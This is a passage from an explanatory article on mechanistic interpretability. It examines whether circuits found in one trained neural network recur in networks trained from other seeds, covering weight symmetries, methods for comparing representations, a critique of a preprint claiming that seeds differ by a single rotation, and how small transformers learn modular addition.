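# One trained network or many: how far circuits found inside a neural network generalise across training runs

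## What is a circuit in a neural network, and why look for it in more than one?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Researchers find the parts of a trained network that carry out a given task and describe what each part does. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Most such studies look at one network. Training the same design again from a different random starting point produces a second network, with different numbers inside it, that usually performs about as well. It is an open question how much of what researchers found in the first network also holds in the second, and much of the value of their findings depends on the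 answer.

### Networks, runs and seeds

A neural network is a function made up of many simple arithmetic steps. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers, each containing many units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Weights stay the same after training, while activations change with the input. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers have often studied, has 124 million weights.

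Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a score for how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples. A run is one complete training, from random starting weights to final weights. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, which are the starting weights and, usually, the order in which the examples arrive. Changing only the seed produces a different network from the same recipe. A population is the set of all networks that one recipe can produce with different seeds, and a study that trains five or fifty of them examines a sample.

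Most language models are transformers, a design whose parts have names of their own. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. If *h*(*l*) stands for the stream at one position after layer *l*, then

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*),

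where *a*(*l*) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and *f*(*l*) the output of a block of ordinary neurons. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to that token and to each one before it, then adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from those positions to the stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all. Since each layer adds to the stream and does not overwrite it, researchers can examine what a single head contributes without having to interpret the whole model at once, as Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out.

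### Circuits and how researchers test them

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave the field much of its vocabulary. It defines a feature as a direction in a layer's activations (one neuron, or a particular weighted combination of neurons) that responds to some property of the input. A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. The paper's best-known example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which some neurons each respond to curved edges at a particular angle. Each of these neurons has strong positive weights from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from detectors for opposing angles. The researchers could work out from the weights how the neurons detect curves. When they set all the weights by hand to follow that method, the result behaved much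 like the original.

Later work widened the definition to let whole components, such as attention heads, be nodes in a circuit. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Suppose a story has mentioned the name Dursley, which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text now reaches another "D". A head in an early layer has already recorded in the residual stream at "urs" that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer matches the new "D" to that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

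A description like this is a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the network. The usual method is ablation, in which the researcher overwrites a component's activation and measures what the network can no longer do. The result depends on the replacement value. Zero is easy to insert, but that activation may never have been zero during training, so the damage may come from the unusual value rather than the lost information. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is safer, though Rai and colleagues describe a case where this also fails. If the activations lie on a circle, their average is the centre, where no real activation falls. Resampling avoids this problem by inserting the activation from a different but comparable input.

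Removing a component, called ablation, shows whether the behaviour needs it. To test whether the component is enough by itself, a researcher disrupts everything and then restores only that component. Ablation also shows how much the behaviour depends on a component. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a small network to combine permutations of five objects, with a loss of about 0.000002. Deleting one part of the computation raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing, while deleting another raised it only to 0.0009.

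### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* made three claims about neural networks. The third, the universality hypothesis, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. Curve detectors appeared in four image networks of different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and so did neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other. Both are low-level features, and Olah and colleagues left open whether they were typical. They also noted that different features can easily be mistaken for the same one. For example, a detector of fur texture and a detector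 of dog bodies will respond to many of the same pictures, but they are importantly different features. Settling the question of universality would require characterising several features properly, showing that those same features form in many networks, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

If universality held in its strongest sense, researchers could compile what Olah and colleagues called a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it when studying each new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and study each from scratch. Sawant and Krejčí argue that without universality the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed. That seems too strong. Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could continue even if universality failed, and that some lessons might transfer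 between networks while others did not.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong from weak universality. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their own networks fitted the weak form, because all of them used one general algorithm but their versions of it differed from seed to seed. They concluded that interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behaviour across networks. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that if only weak universality holds, even a complete mechanistic understanding of one model may fail to generalise to others. The survey concludes that universality and three other hypotheses behind the field each hold in some settings and fail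 in others. Researchers therefore have to assess universality for particular circuits and training recipes.

### From one network to a population

Going from "this network computes X by circuit C" to "networks trained this way compute X by C" means generalising from a sample of one to a population. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, observes that interpretability researchers mostly aim to make general claims of the second kind, yet rarely specify which population they mean. He describes a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, any of which can be varied. Varying only the seed gives about the narrowest population there is, and a circuit that does not recur even there has little chance of recurring across architectures or datasets. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head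 Stability*, ask whether two teams that use the same architecture and data end up with the same attention heads.

Answering this requires a description of C that could be true of a second network. "Head 1 in layer 3" doesn't work because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott lists five ways in which circuits in two networks might correspond. Their components may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, have the same relations to other components, or occupy the same region of weight space. Two networks can match in some of these ways but not others, so the claim that they have the same circuit is vague unless it specifies which. Induction heads are popular examples partly because they correspond well in the first four ways.

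Two networks with the same accuracy can work differently inside. The loss depends on the network's outputs, so it is the same for any two internal arrangements that give the same outputs. Many training recipes add a penalty on large weights, which favours some arrangements over others but doesn't guarantee that only one remains. Schiffman (2026) writes in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* that "Training selects for behavior, not circuitry", and warns that studying a single network risks describing accidents of one training run.

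*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment on 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. All 30 learned to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, with 100% accuracy. For every possible set of hidden units in each network, the experimenters replaced the units' activations with those from a different input and recorded how reliably this transferred the odd-or-even information. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

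Some of that spread may come from the cut-off, since a pair of units that succeeds 89% of the time does not count and a pair at 91% does. The paper notes that this measure of circuit size can change during training while accuracy stays the same. Still, a researcher who studied only one of the ten networks with a two-unit circuit, and reported that circuit as the way such networks solve the task, would have been wrong about 20 of the other 29 by this measure.

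### Four reasons why two runs can look different inside

A mismatch between two networks trained with the same recipe has four possible explanations, which have very different implications for generalising from one network to the population.

The most harmless difference between networks is gauge freedom, which covers changes to a network's weights that leave its output unchanged on every input. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes, though the two versions may look unrelated when compared weight by weight. Networks have other symmetries besides reordering. A claim about circuit C still holds across differences of this kind, provided that it does not depend on how the parts are labelled.

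Indexing variation is a real but limited difference: two networks run the same kind of computation but use different members of a family of possible carriers, such as different frequencies or layers. Take addition on a dial with seven places, numbered 0 to 6, where 3 + 5 comes round to 1. One network could put each number at its own place, turn by three places and then by five, and read off the number where it lands. Another could put each number at twice its own place, so that 3 sits at place 6 and 5 sits at place 3, because ten places is one full turn plus three. Turning by six and then by three ends at place 2, which is where 1 sits. Both networks always get the right answer by rotation, but they use different step lengths. Schiffman found the same kind of variation in three transformers trained on addition around a dial with 53 places: all three used rotations, though not the same ones.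 A claim that C works by rotation therefore carries over to the next run, but a claim about its particular step length does not.

Two networks can also learn different algorithms for the same task. To decide whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s, a network can flip a switch at every 1, or it can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. Both methods give the same answers on short sequences, so test scores on those sequences would not reveal the difference. When a sequence has more 1s than the counter can hold, counting fails but the switch still works. Relabelling cannot turn one method into the other, so a finding about the counter does not carry over to a network that uses the switch. Where indexing variation ends and a different algorithm begins depends partly on how coarsely one describes the computation, and researchers can reasonably disagree about a given case.

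The remaining possibility is that the difference comes from noise in the method of analysis and may not lie in the networks. For example, a procedure that keeps every attention head whose removal lowers performance by more than some threshold can include a borderline head with one batch of prompts and drop it with the next. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined just one model on one task, and the circuits it found still changed with the sample of prompts and with analytic choices that all came from published work. A difference between two runs is therefore evidence about training only to the extent that it exceeds the difference the same method produces when it analyses one network twice.

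These explanations can all apply to the same pair of networks, and telling them apart requires more than one trained network and usually more than one analysis of each. Most research has not worked this way. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI should explain how training produces a model's behaviour, and that researchers should decide deliberately whether details specific to a seed count as noise or as part of what needs explaining. They grant that explaining one finished model can be useful, for example to a company that must answer for its product, and that studying that model alone is then enough. But circuit papers tend to make broader claims. "Most circuit analysis studies a single model", Biderman and colleagues write, and often a single checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. When researchers identify a circuit in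 GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium, in a GPT-2 Small trained from another seed, or in the same network earlier in its training.

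## Which differences between two trained networks are only differences of coordinates?

Before asking whether a circuit from one training run recurs in another, a researcher has to discount gauge freedom, the differences that come only from how each network lays out its computation. A researcher can work out some of these differences from the network's design alone. Others can be found only by fitting one network's activations to another's, and such a fit is harder to check.

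### Gauge freedom in a network with two neurons

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the condition for gauge freedom as

*f*(*g*·*θ*, *x*) = *f*(*θ*, *x*) for every input *x*,

where *θ* stands for the weights, *f*(*θ*, *x*) for the output, and *g*·*θ* for the weights after the change. They also define weaker conditions, under which only the loss stays the same, or the output stays the same only on certain inputs.

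The network *y* = 2 ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂) has two neurons, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. On the input (3, 1), the first neuron outputs 2 and the second outputs 1, so *y* = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Listing each neuron's incoming weights, followed by the two outgoing weights, gives (1, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1). Swapping the two neurons along with their weights changes the list to (0, 1, 1, −1, 1, 2), but *y* stays the same for every input because it is still the sum of the same two terms. A common way to compare two such lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. It treats the lists as vectors, multiplies them entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. Here the products add up to 2 and each vector has length √8, so the cosine similarity is 2/8 = 0.25, even though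 the two networks compute the same function.

The weights of a ReLU network can also be rescaled. Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight leaves *y* unchanged. Doing this to the first neuron turns the original list into (2, −2, 0, 1, 1, 1). Training can remove this freedom with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 8 for the original list and 11 for the rescaled one. Swapping the neurons leaves the sum at 8, so the penalty is the same for either order.

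Multiplying each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives (2, −2) for the first neuron and (0, 1) for the second. Rescaling does not change these products, and swapping the neurons only changes their order. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling if no two neurons switch on along the same line. The two neurons here switch on along different lines, so any other two-neuron network of this form that computes *y* must have the same pair of products.

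Deeper ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, changes to the weights and biases that leave the network's function the same but are not reorderings or rescalings of neurons. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(*ax* + *b*) with *a* = 0 outputs zero everywhere whether *b* is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one setting into the other. Zhao and colleagues report that in their experiments these symmetries became less common as layers grew wider and more common as networks grew deeper. Two deep networks may therefore compute the same function even if no reordering or rescaling matches them.

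### The symmetries of a transformer

Reordering the neurons or attention heads within a transformer layer, together with their weights, does not change the network's output. The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small can be arranged in 479,001,600 orders. Rescaling is an exact symmetry only if the neurons use ReLU or a similar activation function. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant for which doubling the input does not exactly double the output.

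Attention heads also have a continuous freedom. Each head multiplies a token's vector *x* by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and by a matrix W_K to get a key. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, which can be written *x* W_Q W_Kᵀ *x*′ᵀ, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Now pick any invertible matrix *g* (one whose effect another matrix, *g*⁻¹, can undo) and replace W_Q with W_Q *g*⁻¹ and W_K with W_K *g*ᵀ. The new score is

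*x* W_Q *g*⁻¹ (W_K *g*ᵀ)ᵀ *x*′ᵀ = *x* W_Q *g*⁻¹ *g* W_Kᵀ *x*′ᵀ = *x* W_Q W_Kᵀ *x*′ᵀ,

which is the old score. For example, suppose a query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 1), so that the score is 3 + 2 = 5. If *g* has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (0.5, 1.5) and the key becomes (7, 1). Neither looks like what it was before, but the score is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5.

The matrices that carry information out of the head have a similar freedom. W_V, which produces the head's values, can become W_V *g*⁻¹ if the output matrix W_O becomes *g* W_O. What a head does depends only on the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, so comparing W_Q between two runs means very little. Comparing the products can be informative once the residual streams of the two runs are also in the same coordinates. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose building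 transformers out of such invariant products, though they have not tested this on data. They also point out that the usual ways of encoding position can restrict the choice of *g*. Many recent models rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, and in those models only a *g* that commutes with all these rotations leaves the scores unchanged.

Another approach is to remove the freedom to reorder coordinates during training. Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, observe that a fixed reordering inside a layer has no effect, because the layer's weights adapt to it. They trained small attention-only transformers to classify points from labelled examples in the prompt, and drew a new random reordering inside each layer on every pass. The weights could no longer depend on any particular numbering, and they became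 regular enough for the researchers to extract an explicit update rule. Averaged over five training runs, the predictions of the constrained and unconstrained networks agreed closely (*R*² above 0.98 over 10,000 tasks). This supports using the constrained network as a stand-in, although the average gives little information about how far any single unconstrained run departs from the rule.

### When does rotating the residual stream change nothing?

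Suppose we rotate the residual stream at every layer by a matrix *R*, turning each stream vector *h* into *hR*. A rotation here is any matrix that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections. Every matrix that writes to the stream then gets an extra factor *R*, and every matrix that reads from it gets an extra factor *R*ᵀ to undo the rotation. Since *R* *R*ᵀ is the identity, each layer receives exactly what it received before.

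In a transformer without normalisation, this would work for any invertible matrix, not only for rotations. Real transformers normalise the stream before each layer reads it. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The division rules out matrices that stretch some directions more than others. Rotations still work, because they don't change the vector's size and the next matrix can absorb the gains. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and the Pythia models use, also subtracts the average of the entries. This removes the part of the vector along the direction in which all entries are equal, so only rotations that keep that direction fixed are exact symmetries. In a stream of 512 numbers, that still leaves every rotation of the other 511 dimensions. François and Ravera do not claim the full symmetry for practical transformers, and treat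 normalisation, biases and similar details as reducing it.

A change to a network's weights that leaves its function the same can still matter to training. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it using only matrix multiplications. Many internal layouts give the same reconstruction, because the last layer can undo any invertible change to the activations. The training procedure determines which layout a run reaches, and therefore whether the distances between activations agree from run to run. The paper also reports that trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions, so the result is best read as a warning about what may happen in larger networks.

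### Two networks with identical outputs

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows what identical outputs imply about the last layer. Let *γ*(*x*) be the first network's final hidden vector, with *d* entries, and let *Λ* be the readout matrix that turns this vector into a score for every possible next token. Let *γ*\*(*x*) and *Λ*\* be their counterparts in the second network. Suppose that the scores agree on every input, that neither readout matrix discards any direction of the hidden vector, and that the first network's hidden vectors span all *d* dimensions. Then there is exactly one invertible matrix *M* such that *γ*\*(*x*) = *M* *γ*(*x*) for every input, and the readout matrices are related by *Λ* = *Λ*\* *M*, which cancels the change in the hidden vector.

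The proof relies on neither readout discarding anything. The second network's scores therefore determine its hidden vector, so *γ*\*(*x*) equals a fixed matrix times the scores. The same scores are also a fixed matrix times *γ*(*x*), so a single matrix *M* links the two hidden vectors. *M* is invertible, because if it mapped some direction to zero, the first readout, *Λ*\* *M*, would discard that direction. If the readout adds a bias to each score, the hidden vectors can also differ by a constant shift, which makes the relation affine.

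This result justifies comparing last layers up to an affine map, but it assumes that the two networks produce exactly the same scores, which two training runs never do. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version, in which similar outputs force the last layers to be nearly linearly related, with an error that depends on how evenly the readout matrix treats different directions. The more important limit for circuits is that the theorem covers only the last layer, so two networks could compute the same final vector in entirely different ways. Because *M* may stretch some directions and shrink others, two last layers can carry the same information even if no rotation matches them.

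### How comparison methods treat a change of coordinates

Researchers often use cosine similarity to judge how alike two activation vectors are. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested how much this measure depends on the choice of coordinates. Cain trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, multiplied its hidden vectors by an invertible matrix *D*, and multiplied the next layer's weights by *D*⁻¹ to compensate. Every prediction stayed the same, and no output score changed by more than about 0.000015. But the cosine similarity between pairs of hidden vectors changed by 0.133 on average. In a small convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the average change was 0.050.

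The lists of nearest neighbours changed too. For each digit image, Cain found the ten images with the most similar hidden vectors before and after the change, and measured the overlap by dividing the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.72, which means that the two lists shared about 8.4 images. About one neighbour in six therefore changed, not roughly 28% as Cain concludes.

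The demonstration shows that cosine similarities are not properties of the function a network computes. Whether this matters for comparing runs depends on which changes of coordinates actually occur between them. A rotation preserves every cosine, so Cain's effect requires a matrix that stretches. If a hidden layer ends in an elementwise function such as ReLU, no ordinary choice of weights in that layer will produce *Dh* for an arbitrary *D*. Training a network with that design would then be unable to produce networks like Cain's altered ones, even though they compute the same function as the original. More changes of coordinates are possible in the residual stream, where layers write without a final elementwise function.

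Several methods try to discount changes of coordinates, to different degrees. Unit matching pairs each neuron in one network with its best counterpart in the other. It can also reorder one network's weights to fit another's, which researchers use to test whether two runs ended in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted combinations of neurons in each network that correlate as strongly as possible. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) computes the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network, then measures how well the two tables of similarities agree, without comparing neurons directly. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best maps one network's activations onto the other's and measures the remaining difference.

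For example, suppose two neurons respond to four inputs with the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). We make one altered copy by rotating the activations by 45 degrees and another by tripling the second neuron's activations. A score of 1 means that a copy matches the original perfectly.

| Method | Changes that leave the score at 1 | What it can miss or misjudge | Score after a 45° rotation | Score after tripling one neuron |
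|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of units (by correlation) | Reordering and rescaling neurons | The same information in different mixtures of neurons looks like a difference | 0.71 | 1 |
| CCA | Any invertible matrix | A faint, noisy direction counts as much as a dominant one, and with fewer inputs than neurons any two networks match perfectly | 1 | 1 |
| CKA (linear) | Rotation and overall rescaling | A few high-variance directions can dominate the score and hide differences elsewhere | 1 | 0.78 |
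| Procrustes alignment (scaled to equal size) | Rotation and overall rescaling | Stretching looks like a difference, and with few inputs the rotation can fit noise | 1 | 0.89 |

Cain groups CCA and CKA as methods that reduce dependence on coordinates, but the last column shows that only CCA ignores every invertible change of coordinates. The best choice depends on which changes the layer allows. Neurons can be reordered and, with ReLU, rescaled, so matching suits them. The residual stream of a normalised transformer can be rotated, so CKA or Procrustes alignment suits it. Lee and Kondor's theorem allows any invertible matrix for last layers, which suggests CCA or a fitted linear map.

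Researchers dispute whether large models converge on one representation, partly because their methods of comparison disagree. Shi and colleagues rank the common criteria from strong to weak. For example, agreement on all distances guarantees agreement on which inputs are nearest neighbours, but the reverse is not true. A nonlinear change that keeps all distances in the same order leaves every neighbour list unchanged but can still lower CKA, so a pair of models can pass a neighbour test and fail a CKA test without contradiction. The scores also need a baseline, because unrelated activations rarely score exactly zero, and the way researchers set that baseline affects the result. In one family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the best score over all layers turned a rising trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85).

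### One rotation between nine Pythia seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, claims that when transformers of the same design are trained from different seeds, the main difference between them is a single rotation of the residual stream. The main test used Pythia-70m, a language model with 71 million parameters, six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Nine versions trained from different seeds are publicly available.

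McCann's test relies on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The encoder computes which features are present and how strongly, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions. Explained variance measures how close the sum comes to the original vector. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the average activation, and negative for anything worse than that.

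When McCann applied an autoencoder trained on seed 1 to the activations of the other eight seeds, it reconstructed them poorly. Its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across sites in the network, and was negative from the third layer onwards. McCann then fitted a Procrustes rotation from each of the other seeds to seed 1 at each of seven sites. On the rotated activations, the same autoencoder's explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99 without retraining.

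The same thing happened in a much smaller transformer, with 104,448 parameters and 64 numbers in its stream, which learned to track nested brackets of three kinds. Five seeds shared frozen input and output weights, and another five started fully independently. In the independent group, explained variance was between −1.53 and −0.58 before rotation and between 0.965 and 0.987 after it. So in both models, features found in one seed seem to carry over to another once a single matrix has aligned the coordinates.

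McCann goes further, and argues that the fitted rotations are indistinguishable from rotations drawn uniformly at random. The first piece of evidence is how far they are from the identity matrix *I*, the rotation that changes nothing. The squared distance, summed over all entries of the matrix, is

‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d* − 2 tr(*R*),

where tr(*R*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *R*. In a random rotation of many dimensions, the diagonal entries are small, with mixed signs, and nearly cancel out. The distance should therefore be about √(2*d*), which is √1024 = 32 for Pythia's 512 dimensions. The 56 fitted rotations averaged 31.99. The second piece of evidence comes from the angles through which each rotation turns. McCann pooled 28,672 of these and compared them with the angles of randomly drawn matrices. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions,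 found a gap of only 0.0027.

### Does the random rotation tell us anything?

Neither test is very demanding, because a matrix with nothing random about it can pass both. One example is the matrix that moves each of the 512 coordinates along by one place, with the last one going to the front. Its diagonal entries are all zero, so its distance from the identity is exactly 32, and its angles are spaced perfectly evenly around the circle, which is almost how the angles of a random rotation fall. McCann rules out this particular matrix by showing that the fitted rotations are far from every reordering of coordinates (29.6 from the nearest one, where the shift would score 0). But the same shift along a different set of axes would pass all three checks. The *p*-value of 1.000 that McCann reports is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test assumes independent values and the angles within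 one matrix are not independent.

The larger problem is that we should expect a random rotation anyway. Starting weights are normally drawn from a bell curve that favours no direction in the residual stream, so every rotated version of a given start is equally likely. If training uses plain gradient descent, and rotating the residual stream does not change what the network computes, then rotating the starting weights rotates the whole run, including the final network. Two independent starts would therefore end in frames that differ by a uniformly random rotation, and the fitted rotation would be random even if the two networks had learned completely different features.

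The argument is not quite exact for real models. Adam, the optimiser used for most language models, sets a separate step size for each weight, and LayerNorm singles out one direction. Either could in principle pull different runs towards common axes. McCann's result suggests that if this happens in Pythia-70m, the effect is too small for these tests to detect. McCann's comparison within a single run is consistent with this. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of seed 1, the fitted rotation had a distance of only 16.81 from the identity, as expected if a run largely keeps the frame it starts with. That comparison covers one layer of one run. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the preprint, McCann calls it the most dubious part of the work and asks readers to scrutinise the claim of randomness in particular.

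If the randomness says nothing about shared features, the case for them rests on how well the activations match after rotation.

### How good is the match after rotation?

A rotation of 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 free parameters, so a fitted rotation might not hold on new text. The Pythia activations come from 256 texts of 256 tokens each, which makes 65,536 vectors, or about 33.5 million numbers. That is more than 250 numbers for each parameter, so severe overfitting seems unlikely. The effective ratio is lower, though, because activations at neighbouring tokens resemble each other and often vary mainly along a few directions. McCann used the same texts to train and evaluate the autoencoders, and reports no check of the rotation on text that was not used to fit it. Fitting the rotation on half of the texts and scoring it on the other half would provide that check with little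 compute.

Explained variance is also a weak test of whether individual features match. McCann's baseline for the bracket model, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, scored between 0.94 and 0.98. The rotated activations of other seeds scored between 0.976 and 0.990 in the group with shared input and output weights. If vectors with no features can score almost as well as real activations, a high score mainly shows that the rotation has aligned the overall shapes of the two sets of activations. McCann says the rotation account would be wrong if rotated activations failed to beat unrotated ones in some pair of much larger models. That test is easy to pass, because the fit chooses the best of all rotations, including the one that changes nothing.

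A better test is whether the same feature fires on the same tokens. McCann measured the correlation between each feature's strength on seed 1's activations and its strength on another seed's. For Pythia, the average was close to zero before rotation (0.01 to 0.08, depending on the site) and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. In the bracket model, the correlations rose to between 0.27 and 0.74, compared with at least 0.96 for a seed against itself. Rotation clearly reveals similarity that the raw comparison misses, but most of the variation in how individual features fire remains unexplained. McCann calls the residue small, which seems inconsistent with these figures. It could come from stretching that a rotation cannot undo, from imprecise encoders, or from features that differ between seeds.

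The rotation account does not explain another result in the preprint. McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared their dictionaries directly. About 98% of the dictionary directions in one seed had a counterpart in another with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and in Pythia the average best match was between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann does not mention applying a rotation before this comparison. Without one, if the two frames differ by a random rotation, the best match for a given direction among about 4,000 in 512 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.16. McCann explains the result by saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. That cannot be right as stated, because an autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input. If one seed's activations are rotated relative to another's, a decoder that reconstructs them well must be rotated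 too.

The autoencoders may all have started training from the same random dictionary and, with only 65,536 vectors to learn from, stayed close to it. The high match would then reflect the shared start and would not be evidence about the models. Training the autoencoders from different random starts would test this, as would measuring the match between dictionaries after applying the fitted rotation. The match is surprisingly high in any case, since *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) found only 30% of features in common between autoencoders trained from different seeds on a single network. However, EleutherAI, the research group behind the Pythia models, notes earlier work in which autoencoders of McCann's type were more stable.

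The preprint's abstract also says that one rotation transfers steering vectors between models, but the evidence is only that unrotated vectors fail to transfer. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, for example towards positive sentiment. McCann built three on one Pythia seed and added them, unrotated, to other seeds. They disturbed the other seeds' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original seed's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the measure is a distance between output distributions, which cannot be negative, so it cannot show that the effect reversed direction. The post lists an improvement from rotating the vectors among its predictions.

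Other results from the bracket model suggest that its seeds differ by more than rotation. McCann searched for the reordering of heads and neurons, the rescaling and the rotations that would best match one seed's weights to another's. Even in the group with shared input and output weights, the largest remaining mismatch was about 280 times the threshold McCann had set in advance. Hidden symmetries or an incomplete search could explain some of the mismatch.

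Differences in ablation results are harder to attribute to coordinates. Overwriting a head's output with its average has the same effect on the loss whatever coordinates the network uses, so if the seeds differed only in coordinates, matching heads would matter equally in each. McCann compared the effects of ablating ten components across pairs of seeds and found correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. The search may have mismatched some heads, and ten components is a small sample. If the pairing was right, networks that give almost the same outputs rely on their parts to different degrees, which no change of coordinates can remove.

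## When do two networks use the same algorithm with different parts?

Two networks can solve a task in the same way even if no change of coordinates makes them match. The clearest example of this indexing variation is modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, because researchers have worked out almost completely how small networks learn it.

### Grokking

In modular addition, a network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b* between 0 and *p* − 1 and must output *c*, the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on this task, using *p* = 113. The network trained on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Each of the 40,000 training steps used every training question and applied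 weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly.

The network soon answered every training question correctly, but its accuracy on unseen questions stayed low until about step 10,000, which suggests that it had at first memorised the training answers. Accuracy on unseen questions then rose to almost 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. This happened in all five runs that Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds.

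The change inside the network was more gradual than the jump in accuracy suggests. After working out the final circuit, the researchers went back through training and measured the loss with only that circuit, and the loss on the training questions without it. In the main run, memorisation ended at about step 1,400. The general circuit then grew for about 8,000 steps with almost no effect on unseen questions, because the memorised answers still interfered with it. From step 9,400, weight decay removed the memorised part and accuracy on unseen questions jumped. All five runs finished memorising at about the same step, but the later phases came at different times. Networks trained without any regularisation, such as weight decay, did not grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) adopts a similar picture, and hypothesises that only two families of circuits, one memorising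 and one generalising, matter for the loss on this task.

### How the network adds

The general circuit places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. For a frequency *k*, it gives the number *x* the angle 2π*kx*/113, so that the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle *k* times. The computation has four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that gives each input number its starting vector, supplies the cosine and sine of the angles of *a* and *b*.
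2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identity cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B* and its counterpart for sines.
3. For every possible answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113). This equals 1 when *c* is correct, because the angle is then a whole number of turns, and is smaller for every other answer.
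4. The output weights add up these cosines over several frequencies.

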